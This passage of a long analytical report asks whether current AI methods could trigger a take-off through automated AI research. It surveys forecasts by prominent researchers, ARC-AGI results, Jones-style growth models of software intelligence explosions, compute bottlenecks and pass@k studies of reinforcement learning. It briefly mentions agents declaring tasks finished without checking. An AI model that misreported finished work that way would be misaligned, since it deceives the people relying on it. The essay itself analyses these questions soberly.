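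Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a longer estimate. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that in October 2025 Karpathy put AGI a decade away and predicted a "decade of agents", in which companies would gradually turn AI agents into something like employees. Agents at the time lacked the intelligence and context for most jobs. Two months later he tried newer coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). He had changed his mind about coding, the job that matters most for starting a take-off, though not necessarily about every other job.

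Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied to the argument about continual learning in February 2026. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he found the difference between models and human learners an interesting puzzle but thought it probably didn't matter. A model starts with far more knowledge than any employee, and it can learn from the text in front of it, which Amodei places somewhere between human short-term and long-term memory. This might be enough for a research project lasting months, though Amodei can't yet show this.

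By November 2026, Patel had changed his mind about the timing and expected superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeats that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness. GPT-6, he says, can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't be his video editor. However, he now thinks AI can do AI research without those abilities. Automated researchers could then find out how to give models those abilities.

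Patel's argument depends on whether researchers can measure progress towards a better kind of learning. He suggests several tests, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objects that most of the difficulty lies in defining a measure that a system can't improve by cheating. Patel replies that a real advance in learning improves results on many tests at once, as the transformer did.

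Patel's answer is partly convincing, because a trick that raises one score is unlikely to raise ten unrelated ones. But his tests differ greatly in how much time and computing they need. A computer can measure how well a model predicts new text in minutes. The test with general relativity requires training a new model from scratch, and so little writing survives from before 1700 that the model might fail only for lack of data. The tests that come closest to measuring the missing ability may be the ones automated researchers can run least often.

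Patel's change of mind is significant because he understood the sceptical case well and had argued it in public for a year and a half. But it adds little evidence beyond the events that prompted it. Mowshowitz thinks many of the people who revised their forecasts that month were catching up with information they should have acted on earlier.

### Learning from few examples

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion. He divides recent history into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He accepts that scaling worked but thinks it is no longer enough.

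In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because they have something that carries over to new problems. Sutskever thinks that current models resemble the first student. If so, more training on programming problems will make them even better competitors without giving them what the second student has. He estimated that AI that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, which puts it between 2030 and 2045.

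Chollet, a former Google engineer, turned a similar idea into a test. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a system that does well only after enormous practice shows little intelligence. In his ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. Afifi-Sabet reports in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that in 2024 Chollet called language models a dead end and said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. In 2025, after reasoning models began to solve his puzzles, he cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five.

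The scores since then have risen quickly:

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 | 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | low single digits at its release in March 2025 | about 54% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best score at its release in March 2026 | 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |

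ARC-AGI-3 is the most relevant of these because its small games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the same model scored 99.9% with software that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models, but the higher one also matters here because such software is part of current technology.

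Models scored near zero on each new version of the test at first, while people found it manageable. A sceptic can argue that models that learnt like people would not have failed three times. The earlier versions were also public, so companies could train on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation itself does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

Yet the gap on the third version shrank in six months from almost the full range to a little over a third of it, and the companies have not announced any change in their basic method. These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot handle unfamiliar problems. They are weaker evidence against Sutskever's claim, because nobody knows how much the models practised on similar games. The remaining argument is that models need far more practice than people. That makes them expensive to train, but an AI company may be able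 to afford to train them for a single job, AI research.

### Reliability where nobody can check

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough on their own. He says they learn what is plausible and therefore produce false statements. He wants to combine them with symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. More tuning might not eliminate the false statements, because no program can check whether a biography or a business plan is sound.

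Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, still lists inventing facts among the errors that machines make and most people don't. Musk had predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus doubts it and has twice offered to bet him a million dollars on such predictions. But even if Marcus is right about 2027, a take-off could still happen before 2035.

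He also claims that companies have quietly adopted his solution. In Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he says that since late 2023 they have surrounded their models with conventional software, while telling the public that they are only making the models bigger. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, which ran to more than 500,000 lines. Researchers at universities in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. Such software helps with familiar failures, such as declaring a task finished without checking or forgetting the middle of a long job.

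The share of code is weak evidence of which part does the reasoning. Much of the software handles permissions and memory, and it could not write a program without the model. But if Marcus is right that explicit rules were what was missing, companies have already found them and are improving them by ordinary engineering. This report counts scaffolding as current technology, so his best evidence supports the incremental view, even if he deserves credit for predicting that models would need scaffolding.

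Marcus was less accurate about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon solve important open problems. Marcus called this prediction "pure fantasy". An OpenAI model appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Mathematicians may need years to confirm that proof, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

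The philosopher Toby Ord defends part of the sceptical view. He accepts that AI is starting to automate proofs but sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, replies that these abilities matter more in mathematics than in AI research, because mathematicians want understanding and often value a proof for the theory it leads to, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works. This description of AI companies is largely true for everyday improvements. But a company still has to decide which recipes deserve a large experiment, and Ord's doubt applies to that decision too.

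### What surveys of researchers show

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, surveyed AI researchers for its 2025 panel on the future of the field. Of the 475 respondents, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, according to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*.

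AAAI asked whether scaling up would produce AGI, though people often cite the result as a verdict on whether AI will take off soon. A respondent could doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still expect it to automate AI research, which is a narrower job. "Scaling up" suggests bigger models and more data, and respondents may not have had tools or large-scale reinforcement learning in mind. The question also gave no date, so someone who expected a breakthrough in 2028 and someone who expected one in 2080 could both have answered "very unlikely". Voss says that the respondents pointed to diminishing returns from hardware and good training data. These are reasons to think that scaling will run out, not that the models lack a basic ability.

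Researchers' forecasts from about the same time have not held up well. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. If the September proof holds, that median was about 28 years too late. Todd found that superforecasters, the public and he himself had also underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

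These mistakes don't refute the AAAI respondents. Most of the forecasts that turned out too slow were about benchmarks, mathematics or revenue, and a sceptic would expect current methods to do best in mathematics. Forecasters who expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now were right. The record is a good reason to distrust claims that AI is decades from mastering a checkable task, but it is weaker evidence about abilities that are hard to check.

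### From a missing insight to decades

Even if current technology isn't enough, a take-off isn't necessarily decades away. Sutskever, Chollet and Patel all thought that something basic was missing, yet Sutskever's range begins in 2030, Chollet's estimate falls around the same year, and Patel's 2025 estimate for continual learning was 2032. A sceptic who thinks a take-off is decades away needs a reason to expect the missing insight to come late.

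History is the obvious place to look. These are four major advances behind current AI, with the time from the first influential demonstration to wide use:

| Advance | Demonstration | Wide use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each weight | 1986 | about 2012 | 26 years |
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | about 2012 | 23 years |
| The transformer | 2017 | about 2020 | 3 years |
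| Large-scale reinforcement learning on language models | 2019 | 2022 to 2025 | 3 to 6 years |

The first two took so long mainly because computers were too slow and datasets too small. Neither shortage is nearly as severe now, so a good idea could spread within a few years. The necessary insight might even have been published already. But the dates depend on where you start counting. The mathematics of backpropagation goes back to 1970, and reinforcement learning is much older than language models.

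There have been four advances in the forty years since 1986, an average of one per decade. If advances arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more by the end of 2034 would be 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55%. One of the four is reinforcement learning on language models, which counts here as fine-tuning, and excluding it lowers the chance to 45%. At one advance per decade, the chance of waiting more than twenty years for the next would be only about 14%.

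If AI needed two new insights, the chance of getting both by the end of 2034 would be about 19%. If it needed three, the chance would be about 5%. The case for a long wait is therefore much stronger if LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever have each identified a separate problem than if they are describing the same problem in different ways.

These percentages deserve little weight, since they rest on only four cases, all chosen because they turned out to matter. The chance is lower if we count only the right insight and allow time for companies to put it to use, but far more people now work on AI than in 1986, with vastly better computers, which raises it. The calculation is mainly useful for showing that a take-off could need one more insight and still happen before 2035.

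AI might also shorten the wait for new insights. According to Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did. By then, several researchers had already identified attention, the mechanism at its centre, as a useful way to connect distant parts of a text. Somebody still had to combine the pieces and test the result, and current AI is good at this kind of persistent search among existing ideas. But it would have saved only two years in this case, and somebody had to think of attention first.

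Patel also questions how much big insights matter. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from new ways of filtering text and generating artificial text, which is ordinary work for machine-learning researchers. But their comparison begins two years after the transformer appeared, so it shows how much progress is possible between major insights, not whether another one is necessary.

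Someone can expect a long wait and still take an early take-off seriously. The AI researcher Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, but in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert.

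## When automated research would sustain its own acceleration

Some people expect AI to automate AI research but still don't expect a take-off. They think automated researchers would speed up progress, but that the speed-up would fade because each discovery would make the next one harder. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the Interconnects blog, predicts that models will become central to their own development but that friction will prevent runaway improvement. It argues that as a company adds agents and computing power, more work gets lost or repeated. The essay draws on Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that a "complexity brake" makes progress harder as scientists learn more about intelligence.

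The dispute is about whether the feedback from better AI is strong enough to overcome this brake. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) calls the threshold at which it does "self-sustaining acceleration". Above it, AI progress would keep speeding up even if a company hired no more people and bought no more computers.

### The growth equation

Most attempts to find the threshold start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it gives the growth rate of software efficiency as

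growth rate = c · E^λ · S^(−β)

- S is software efficiency, the amount of useful work a company's AI does on a given amount of hardware.
- E is research effort, which can come from people or AI.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly the pace responds to effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly discoveries get harder. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the pace that a given effort can achieve.
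- c is a constant that sets the starting pace.

When β is above zero, a team of fixed size makes slower and slower progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate.

Automated research changes E. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, then doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. E therefore doubles whenever S does, and the equation becomes

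growth rate = c · S^(λ−β)

Progress now speeds up as software improves only if λ is greater than β. The returns to research, r, are λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1.

Suppose β is 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before if r is 1.2, and about 1.23 times as long if r is 0.7. If the first doubling takes eight months, the fifth takes less than five months at r = 1.2 and more than eighteen months at r = 0.7.

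Taken literally, the first case leads to infinite efficiency in a little over five years, because the doubling times shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that period. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Something would stop the process first. Researchers might run out of possible improvements or reach steps they can't shorten, such as training runs. The equation could still describe much of the growth before then, just as exponential growth describes a population well until food runs short.

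An r slightly above 1 also doesn't guarantee a dramatic take-off. With β at 1 and r at 1.2, software would have to become 100,000 times more efficient before the loop alone made progress ten times faster. With r at 1.5, a hundredfold improvement would be enough. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible, so how far r is above 1 matters a great deal.

### What past progress suggests about r

Researchers can estimate r from historical data without measuring λ and β separately. If progress stays steady while research effort grows, the extra effort must be just offsetting the growing difficulty. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

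Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took this approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared how quickly efficiency had doubled in several areas of AI with how quickly research inputs had grown, and estimated that r was between 1 and 4. They concluded that software progress would probably outpace the growth in effort needed to sustain it.

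Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares that range with other published estimates and adds one of his own, which is the last in this table:

| Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
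| Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges are wide partly because nobody outside the companies knows how fast software efficiency is improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that it triples each year and that research effort also triples, which makes r exactly 1. They also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1 with the same growth in effort.

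Research effort is also difficult to measure. Tadepalli measures it by the growth in staff at AI companies, but computing power has grown faster than staff, and researchers use it for experiments. Some of the progress credited to extra staff may have come from extra computing power. An automated loop on fixed hardware would not get that extra computing power, so its r would be lower than the historical one.

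Historical estimates also describe human researchers. If a thousand copies of one model duplicate each other's work more than a thousand people do, λ is lower for AI, and so is r. Ho and Whitfill want researchers to test such questions directly (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025). Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing what they achieve. This would be expensive, but cheaper with AI labour than with people.

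### Experiments need computers

Automated researchers could lack the computing power to test all their ideas. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times faster than a person, which would give their companies 900 times as much mental labour. The interviews suggested that a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably still hold back progress.

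The effect depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that labour often can't easily replace equipment in other parts of the economy. One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.7, where zero would mean neither could replace the other at all.

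If AI research worked like manufacturing, and labour L and computing power K started out equally important, research output would be (½·L^(−0.4) + ½·K^(−0.4))^(−2.5). As L grows without limit with K fixed, its term shrinks toward zero, and output levels off at about 5.7 times its starting level. Unlimited free researchers would therefore produce one large speed-up, after which the loop would stall until the company bought more computers.

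But AI researchers might well find a way to run an experiment with fewer resources, whereas factory workers can't usually redesign a machine to do the same job with a tenth of the equipment. AI researchers could also stop bad experiments early or choose better ones. Cunningham and colleagues say that an attempt to measure substitution in AI research was inconclusive. Until someone gets a clearer result, the manufacturing figure shows only that the bottleneck could be severe.

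A related problem is that better algorithms may only help on bigger computers. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues estimates that better pre-training methods raised efficiency 1.5-fold a year in small training runs and 2.5-fold in the largest ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, the available computing power limits the total gain from better algorithms. A company that stopped buying computers would then eventually stop making progress, however many discoveries its AI made.

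Yet researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to do such runs. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware would have a reason to look for methods that work well with that much computing power. Academic researchers, who have far fewer computers than the companies, already do this to some extent.

### Training takes time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company may have to train a new model before it benefits from a better training method. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time needed to complete the feedback loop once. If every generation took at least three months, there could be no more than four a year, and capability couldn't become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation improved on the last.

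But capability could rise fast enough for most people to call it a take-off without ever becoming infinite. In most models based on the growth equation, long-run growth either doesn't accelerate or takes capability to infinity in finite time. Ord shows that there are possibilities in between. If capability A grows at a rate proportional to A·log A, it rises faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Starting from 2, it would reach about 7 after one unit of time, 170 after two and 1.1 million after three.

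Companies could also use some of their software gains to shorten training. If a new method doubles training efficiency, a company can train an equally good model in half the time, a better model in the same time, or something in between. Post-training an existing model is faster still. The need to retrain is therefore a reason to expect a slower take-off, but it doesn't rule out a take-off unless there is a long minimum training time.

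### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

When software efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of its AI, but this doesn't make the AI twice as capable. Ord points out that many models of an intelligence explosion are really models of a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence need not. He thinks of these models as something like a lower limit, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

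Tadepalli thinks the distinction between more efficient and more capable AI could make a take-off harder. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides research into many tasks, each of which AI either can or can't do. More efficient AI produces more on the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI takes over tasks from people.

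A self-sustaining acceleration requires both automating more tasks and improving efficiency. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks, and a company can run unlimited copies at no cost. People still have to do the other 10%. If extra work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another, research can go at most ten times faster than with people alone. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well work on one task can substitute for work on another, the limit is about 370 times. Automating more tasks raises the limit, but without better efficiency, the company has to spread the same computers over more tasks.

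Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to work out how quickly AI is taking over tasks. He assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He uses the 96 tasks in METR's tests to estimate how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people did 10% of the work before a doubling, they would do about 4% after it.

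He gives each kind of improvement its own version of r. For capability it is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency it is only 1.07, so efficiency seems more likely to be the obstacle. But the capability figure depends on tests that include few of the decisions that make research hard, such as which project to drop after a month of poor results. If those decisions are hard to automate for reasons other than how long they take, the true figure could be much lower.

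Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, and including it would make an explosion less likely.

The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

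### How much progress does extra AI labour produce?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. His argument follows the loop through three steps:

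1. Better test scores bring a smaller improvement in real research. OpenAI's models completed 80% of its internal research tasks without help only when those tasks would take a person about 15 minutes. Based on the models' test scores, Naam would have expected about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times as long.
2. More AI activity brings a smaller increase in useful work. OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.
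3. More research and computing bring a smaller improvement in the next model. Training and longer thinking both give diminishing returns, and Anthropic reports that it has needed more powerful AI to maintain its current pace.

Losses like these multiply, so fairly ordinary ones can produce a large shortfall. In a simplified example, if a 1% increase at each of three steps produced only a 0.5% increase at the next, a 1% improvement in AI would lead to a further improvement of only 0.125%. This is an eighth of what the loop would need to sustain its own acceleration, a fraction within Naam's range.

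The second step seems the weakest. If the relationship between tokens and experiments held steady, doubling the tokens would produce only about 7% more experiments, and doubling the experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens.

However, the number of experiments is a poor measure of research. Researchers might use AI to design better experiments or analyse the results more carefully, neither of which would raise the count. They may also have had too few computers to run many more. Heavy use is also recent. OpenAI reports that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026 but was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August. People may need longer than that to learn to use it well. Naam's figures show that using more tokens doesn't automatically produce more research, but they don't measure how much better the research became.

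Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* extends the argument to large groups of agents. He accepts that they can finish many tasks faster, but finds that adding agents does much less to help them solve harder problems. According to Naam, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That would put λ at about 1.4, although in Jones's model it is normally at most 1 to allow for duplicated work.

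If λ and β are both lower, r can stay the same, and a take-off is slower. But if λ is lower only for AI, because copies of a model tend to have the same ideas, then r falls and the loop may not sustain itself.

Some evidence suggests that AI labour runs into stronger diminishing returns than human labour. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) describes how agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. In a contest to train a small language model faster, agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human contributors could still achieve a further 1% speed-up for about $2,500. The result for agents comes from a single run on one problem, so it is suggestive at best.

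Around 10,000 agents worked at once for 88 hours on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Nobody has reported how far a hundred agents would have got in the same time, so Naam is right that we can't infer what the extra agents contributed from the size of the group. However, each generation of models at an automated company would provide better researchers as well as more of them, and experiments that vary only the number of agents can't measure the benefit of better ones.

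### How much each new model would have to help

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking how much a better model has to increase research effort. They express the strength of the loop as three numbers multiplied together:

- The return to research, which is r. They use 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year.
- The increase in research effort from a given increase in AI capability. They have almost no direct evidence for this.
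- The increase in capability from a given increase in software efficiency. They put this at about 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with training compute.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so the unknown number has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to increase research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15% more productive.

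To check this against experience, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. To reach it, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive over the same period.

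Even the fourfold gain is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own estimates and labour is only one part of research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, those figures would give only 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would have to be about three to seven times stronger. That range overlaps with Naam's estimate, which suggests that much of the difference between his result and the more optimistic one depends on how much AI helps researchers.

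An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If research effort had doubled over the last four points, the gain would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is a reasonable argument that the loop was too weak on average up to mid-2026, but it can't show that the loop was still too weak at the end of that period.

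The loop could also cross the threshold and then fall back below it. AI will probably improve some parts of training more than others. If those parts account for half the cost, making them free would only double overall efficiency, and the other half would then limit further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI's progress could accelerate in optimising software and other easily checked work but be slower in the messier tasks that make up most of the economy.

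### Fast progress below the threshold

A take-off could still happen with r below 1. Automating research may sharply increase research effort, which speeds up progress even if that progress then gradually slows. Suppose software efficiency was doubling every eight months when full automation raised research effort tenfold, with β at 1 and r at 0.7. Progress would immediately speed up fivefold. The first year would bring about as much progress as three years at the old pace, and the speed-up would last more than two and a half years.

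*Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports a similar result from a technical note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. With r at 0.7 and no additional computing power, the note's model still produces 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation. Whether that counts as a take-off depends on the definition, but it is much faster than usual. To rule out such a speed-up, people who expect r to be below 1 therefore have to show either that full automation would bring only a small jump in effort or that automation would happen slowly.

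Automation might well happen slowly. *The AI explosion might never happen* summarises a 2023 model by Davidson in which AI takes a median of 2.9 years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, with an 80% range from under a year to more than twelve years. If automation takes a decade, companies would use up many of the easier discoveries in the meantime, and there might never be a sudden jump.

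Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two feedback loops besides better software, in which AI designs better chips or helps to produce more of them. A company can also spend the revenue from better AI on more computers. These loops could push progress over the threshold even if software couldn't do it alone. They are slower than the software loop, but some could have an effect before 2035.

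A shortage of data outside mathematics and coding might weaken all of these loops. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) argues that learning efficiently from little data will probably require a new method. The shortage would be less of an obstacle to starting a take-off in AI research than to extending it to work that computers can't easily check.

### What the measurements of November 2026 put in question

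METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace came after most of these calculations. It casts most doubt on the figure of 9% per point, which relies on a survey from April 2026 and an average going back to early 2025. If AI caused most of the speed-up, as METR estimated, each recent improvement in AI may have helped research considerably more than the average suggests. The finding also casts doubt on Naam's figures, which cover OpenAI only up to the summer.

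The standard way of estimating r also has a problem, because dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort works only while progress is steady. If the pace has doubled, researchers need new figures for both and must also account for the change of pace. Research effort has clearly changed. OpenAI says the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

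A faster pace doesn't mean that r is above 1. With λ at 0.7, a company could double its pace with 2.7 times the research effort it needed to offset the growing difficulty of discoveries. Some of that effort could come from computers it had bought. *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Critics also complained that Anthropic had removed so much data from METR's public report that outsiders couldn't check the result properly.

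The threshold assumes fixed hardware, but Anthropic's hardware was not fixed, so the measurements barely test whether computing power for experiments would be a bottleneck. A company could test this more directly by keeping automated researchers on the same computers for several months and recording whether each doubling of efficiency took less time than the last.

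## What experiments show about the limits of fine-tuning

AI research can keep accelerating only if each round of improvement produces better automated researchers. Post-training has recently been the quickest way to improve a model, so a take-off from current technology depends partly on how much post-training can improve models.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only draws out abilities it acquired in pre-training. If it only draws them out, the gains will stop once the model does reliably what it could already do occasionally. Further progress would then have to come from better pre-training, which takes longer and costs more. That would slow the loop in which AI improves AI, but it wouldn't prove that AI needs a new insight, because larger pre-training runs are also current technology.

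### The pass@k test

If training raises a model's score on an ordinary test from 10% to 30%, the score alone doesn't show whether the model learnt to solve new problems or became more consistent on problems it used to solve occasionally. In the pass@k test, the model makes k attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model (one that has only had pre-training) has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first problem 60% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 30% on average and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the base model's chance of failing every time on a given problem is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%, so it scores over 99% on average, while the trained model scores 50%. The base model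 overtakes the trained model at 35 attempts per problem.

In practice, researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one correct attempt. That chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If one of ten attempts is correct, pass@5 is 50%.

Reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to reward, and pass@k shows whether a model produces any. A high pass@k doesn't make the model useful by itself, because somebody still has to find the correct attempt among the wrong ones.

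### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six sets of problems, ranging from school arithmetic to competitions. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them on every set when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems on one set than its trained version did. Results were similar for coding problems and problems with pictures.

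The researchers also trained a 7-billion-weight model themselves and tested it as it went along. These are its scores, in percent, on the 2,000 problems it trained on and on 821 new problems of the same kind:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
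| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Fine-tuning made the model much more reliable but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. Given enough attempts, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME math competition. Its fine-tuned version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a batch of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the fine-tuned version solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

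Some of the base models' successes were luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, and found at least one sound solution in five of the six clear cases. They may have been lenient, since one of the two answers they print as examples of correct reasoning has 1,924 − 805 instead of 2,024 − 905, and is right only because the two mistakes cancel. Luck is less likely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

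But even if reinforcement learning never extends what a model can do, it could still draw out much more of the model's existing ability. After training with any of the six algorithms the researchers tried, the model's score on new problems with one attempt was still more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. Closing that gap would more than double the trained model's score.

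Another kind of post-training did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's much larger R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. But the new abilities came from a stronger model, and the world's best model has no stronger one to learn from.

### Longer training and harder problems

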